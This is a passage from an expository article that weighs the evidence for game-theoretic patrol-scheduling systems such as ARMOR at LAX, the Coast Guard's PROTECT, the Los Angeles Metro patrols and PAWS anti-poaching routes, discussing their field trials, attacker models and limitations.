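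| Metro crime patrols | Yes | What he has seen of the patrol so far |

If a patrolling game requires an attacker who sees where the patroller is, only the crime patrols come close to qualifying. Even the criminal in their model takes opportunities as he finds them and does not wait for the best moment. The fare patrols are closer to games in which the attacker does not see the patroller.

### Evidence from the airport

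Terrorists may watch a target for 18 to 36 months, a senior airport police official told Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008). *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before ARMOR, the airport's police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and rotated it among the roads in a fixed order. An attacker who watched for that long could easily have worked out the order and chosen a day when his road had no checkpoint. ARMOR removed this weakness by choosing places at random and moving checkpoints during the day. The police also began running several checkpoints at once, but that was because their budget had grown.

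It is harder to say how much safer the airport became. Taylor and colleagues calculated that three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protect it better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability. The calculation assumes the same target values and perfectly rational attacker as ARMOR, so it shows how much the optimization helps if the model is right but does not test the model.

Experiments with volunteers tested one of these assumptions, that the attacker is perfectly rational. The volunteers played a computer game in which they tried to steal treasure from pirates, whose defenses represented the airport's. ARMOR's plans did better than uniformly random ones in every version of the game, whether the players could observe the defense perfectly, partly or not at all. This is evidence that the plans do not depend on a perfectly rational opponent, although volunteers playing for small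 payments may behave very differently from terrorists.

The airport's records are less informative. In January 2009, seven checkpoint stops turned up firearms and led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging and suggest that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers at a high rate. But they do not report how many cars were stopped or how many firearms were found under the old schedule, and a driver with a gun in the car may not be planning to attack the airport.

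Taylor and colleagues reject testing ARMOR by switching it on and off on different days, which they consider impractical at best and unethical at worst. Such an experiment would also miss deterrence, because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without the system. They rely partly on security experts, who praised ARMOR, and on the police, who could override its schedules but chose not to. Both suggest that the schedules had no obvious faults, but an expert cannot easily tell whether a random schedule has the right probabilities.

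### Mock attackers in Boston

The Coast Guard has used PROTECT in Boston since April 2011. Before then, crews made few patrols on one day of the week and many on another, and on some days they visited more valuable targets less often than less valuable ones. Both patterns disappeared under PROTECT. This shows that the crews followed a better plan, at least by the model's standards, but not that the plan would stop an attack.

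The Coast Guard also asked a team of mock attackers to assess the port from the viewpoint of a group linked to al-Qaeda. The team found that the patrols deterred attackers better after PROTECT than before, though An and colleagues report this only as a "positive trend," without figures. The team had meanwhile given the boat crews better guidance on how to patrol, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the schedule and how much from this guidance.

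The other evidence from Boston has the same problem. There were no documented reports of illicit activity in the port before PROTECT, and crews reported more of it afterwards. The increase may be due to better schedules that sent crews to the right places, but it may also be due to better guidance on what to look for and report.

Some apparent failures were due to chance. One user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days and asked whether the program was broken. If each of 60 patrols starts in a randomly chosen hour of the day, the chance that a given hour is never chosen is (23/24)^60, or about 8%. On average, almost two of the 24 hours will be missing. An and colleagues had to write a short introduction to probability for the Coast Guard, because planners who mistake such gaps for errors may start changing a schedule that works.

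PROTECT later spread to New York, Houston, Los Angeles and Long Beach, and the Coast Guard began using a related system for ferry escorts in April 2013, according to *Physical security to cybersecurity* (2015). Defense Media Network reports that the Coast Guard had picked Boston as the test port partly for its simple geography, so the results there may not carry over to larger harbors.

### Attackers who do not optimize

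Earlier systems assumed that the attacker always picks the best target. PROTECT instead uses a quantal response model, in which he is more likely to pick a better target but sometimes picks a worse one. If an attack on target *i* is worth *U*ᵢ to him on average, he chooses it with probability

e^(λ*U*ᵢ) / (sum over all targets *j* of e^(λ*U*ⱼ)).

With λ = 0 the attacker chooses completely at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always choosing the best target. If two targets are worth 1 and 2 to him, he picks the better one 62% of the time with λ = 0.5, 82% with λ = 1.5 and 98% with λ = 4. Coast Guard experts thought a broad range of values was plausible. An and colleagues chose 1.5 because the resulting plan did best on average against attackers with λ between 0.5 and 4.

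In the earlier example with two rooms worth 1 and 3, the minimax guard spends 3/4 of her time in the more valuable room, which limits the expected damage to 0.75 in the worst case. Against an attacker with λ = 1.5, she does best to spend about 84% of her time there. He still attacks the valuable room fairly often, although it is now the worse choice for him, and the average damage falls to 0.71. But if she uses this plan against an attacker who makes no mistakes, he will always attack the other room, and the expected damage will be 0.84.

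A minimax plan keeps its guarantee only if the crews carry it out exactly. An and colleagues simulated crews whose probability of covering each target differed from the plan by up to 0.1 or 0.2. With these errors, the quantal response plan did better than the minimax plan against every simulated attacker, including those who rarely made mistakes. Minimax typically leaves several targets equally weak, so random errors are likely to make at least one of them weaker. The quantal response plan usually has only one weakest target, and an error elsewhere matters less.

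These are simulations based on Boston's target values. Nobody has measured λ for real terrorists, and An and colleagues leave the choice of a suitable value to future work.

### What an interrupted patrol should do next

The first Metro schedules often failed within hours. In five early trials, interruptions broke the schedule four times, typically when an officer had to write a citation, make an arrest or deal with an emergency. The officers then missed their next train, which made the rest of the schedule useless.

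Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, replaced the fixed schedule with a Markov decision process, a model in which the result of each action is partly random. For example, an officer who plans to catch a train may still be at the station ten minutes later. The solution to the model specifies what to do at every station and on every train at every time, including places the officers would reach only after a delay. Officers carry the plan on a smartphone and press a button for new instructions when something holds them up.

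The developers did not know how likely delays were or how long they would last. They generated many random versions of the model with delays of up to 30 minutes, computed a plan for each, and tested every plan on all the versions. They then chose the plan with the best worst-case revenue.

Simulations of the Metro's Red Line with six patrol units and ten-minute delays compared this approach with two simple rules for officers whose original schedule had broken down.

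| What delayed officers do | Fare evasion with a 5% chance of delay | Revenue lost when the chance of delay rises from 0 to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to base | 74.3% | 75.4% |
| Choose their next actions at random | 43.9% | 37.0% |
| Follow the updated plan | Little higher than without delays | 3.6% |

Without delays, the first two rules gave an evasion rate of only 11.2%. Delays raise the rate so steeply because the simulated passengers know exactly how often officers check their trip. If the chance of a check falls from 1.6% to 1.4%, every passenger on that trip stops paying. Real passengers would probably react less sharply, since few know these probabilities and some would pay anyway.

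### Three weeks on the Blue Line

Delle Fave and colleagues then tested the new plans on real passengers. On 21 weekdays in July and August 2013, a team of two officers patrolled the Metro's Blue Line for up to two hours a day. They used game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and schedules that chose every action with equal probability on the other ten. The officers did not know which kind they had. With either kind, they could ask for a new schedule after a delay, or leave a place they thought unproductive and continue from a better one.

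| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic | Uniformly random |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Passengers caught without a ticket | 15.52 | 9.55 |

Officers with the game-theoretic schedules caught 63% more fare evaders than those with random schedules, a statistically significant difference. Delays interrupted the patrol on 18 of the 21 days and lasted 12 minutes on average, so being able to update the plan was useful. The officers never chose to leave a game-theoretic schedule, but they left the random one on eight of ten days. The random schedules therefore did worse even with some help from the officers' own judgment.

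Nearly all of the improvement came from checking more passengers. The officers caught about 16% of the passengers they checked under both kinds of schedule. The game-theoretic schedules used passenger numbers to send officers to busier trains and stations, while the random ones did not. A simple rule to go where the crowds are might have worked just as well. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge this but did not have time to test it.

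They expect such a rule to fail in the long run because passengers would learn where the officers go. The trial did not test this advantage of random patrols, because three weeks of short patrols gave passengers little chance to learn. A year-long comparison could test it, but security agencies are reluctant to allow experiments that might interfere with everyday policing for so long. The Sheriff's Department had already advised against testing the old fixed schedules again because it could not accept a failure in service.

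The statistical test also makes the result look more certain than it is. It treats each half-hour of patrol as a separate observation because the officers checked different passengers each time. But half-hours from the same day had the same two officers and similar conditions, and there were only 21 days.

### Computed and hand-made schedules compared

The closest thing to a field trial for terrorism was an exercise with 80 security personnel at ten Metro stations. Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues (2014) compared a schedule made by police planners with one made by their software in *Security Games in the Field*. Both schedules lasted three hours and provided the same total patrol time. Experts at the stations did not know which schedule was in use. Every 30 minutes, they rated how much they agreed with 11 statements about security on a scale from 0 to 6.

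The computed schedule had higher average ratings on all 11 statements, but the difference was statistically significant on only four, which were general statements about topics such as efficiency and the feeling of safety. A two-page summary, also called *Security Games in the Field*, instead reports 12 statements, a scale from 0 to 5, and a lower rating for the computed schedule on one statement.

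Unlike the human planners, the software sent the most effective teams to the most important stations and told every team which level of the station to patrol. The planners let the teams choose their levels, and the teams ended up patrolling the same ones. The planners also needed a whole day to produce their schedule. The saving in labor is a convincing advantage, since agencies might need new schedules every day during a period of high threat.

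The comparison of security is weaker. The officers followed the human schedule in the morning and the computed one in the afternoon, when they already had three hours of practice. Repeating the exercise in the opposite order would have helped separate the effects of practice and scheduling. The ratings also measure how secure a station looked to experts, which may differ from how hard it would have been to attack.

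The crime patrols had an even smaller test. Two teams of two officers patrolled 14 stations for two hours on each of two days, and made two arrests and wrote five citations. The software often sent them to stations with many past crimes and to neighboring stations, where it predicted criminals would go to avoid the police. The officers found the schedules easy to follow, but the test had no comparison, so it could not show whether the patrols reduced crime.

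Even a good plan may fail if its users do not understand it. In the fare trial, officers took several days to realize that they could update their schedules without calling the dispatcher. Delle Fave and colleagues recommend that researchers spend time with the officers before a test, as they did for several months on the Metro.

### When the target values are wrong

A delay is obvious to the officers, and a smartphone can record when they choose to leave the schedule. A wrong target value is much harder to notice because the patrol runs smoothly and no attack exposes the mistake.

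Taylor and colleagues tested ARMOR by multiplying all the defender's losses from successful attacks by four. The plan did not change with one or three checkpoints, and it changed only slightly with two. This is a mild test, because it leaves the targets' relative values to the defender unchanged. Errors in the relative values can do much more harm. For example, a guard who treats rooms worth 1 and 3 as equally valuable doubles the worst-case damage. Taylor and colleagues warn that arbitrary changes in the values can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

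Users' complaints are one of the few ways to discover such mistakes. A Coast Guard user objected that PROTECT kept sending boats to the same area. An and colleagues found that the area's value was about ten times that of the areas the boats rarely visited, so the schedule was correct for those values. The values came from a contractor's estimates of economic damage and loss of life, and a complaint like this gives the agency a reason to check them again.

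### Rangers and poachers

PAWS, which combines game theory with machine learning, helps rangers decide where to look for poachers' traps. Rangers first tested it in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in April 2014. Since then, rangers using PAWS have removed tens of thousands of traps in countries including Uganda and Cambodia.

Each of those traps could have killed an animal, so the benefit is more tangible than a rating of how safe a station looks. But rangers would also have found traps on their usual routes, and the total rises if they walk farther or if poachers set more traps. Measuring what PAWS adds would require comparing the traps found per kilometer on computed and ordinary routes, in similar areas and at the same time of year. Even then, a fall in the number of traps found could mean that poachers had given up or that they had moved to places the rangers did not search.

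### Which systems are still running

Published sources document when these systems started much better than whether they are still in use. Taylor and colleagues described ARMOR as in use at the airport in 2010, and *Physical security to cybersecurity* described PROTECT as in use in Boston and New York in 2015. In 2025, Kůr and colleagues still listed the airport, air marshal, Coast Guard, Metro and Ugandan systems as practical applications of security games. But the works they cite for these systems date from 2008 to 2014, so the list does not show that any of these agencies still schedules its patrols this way.
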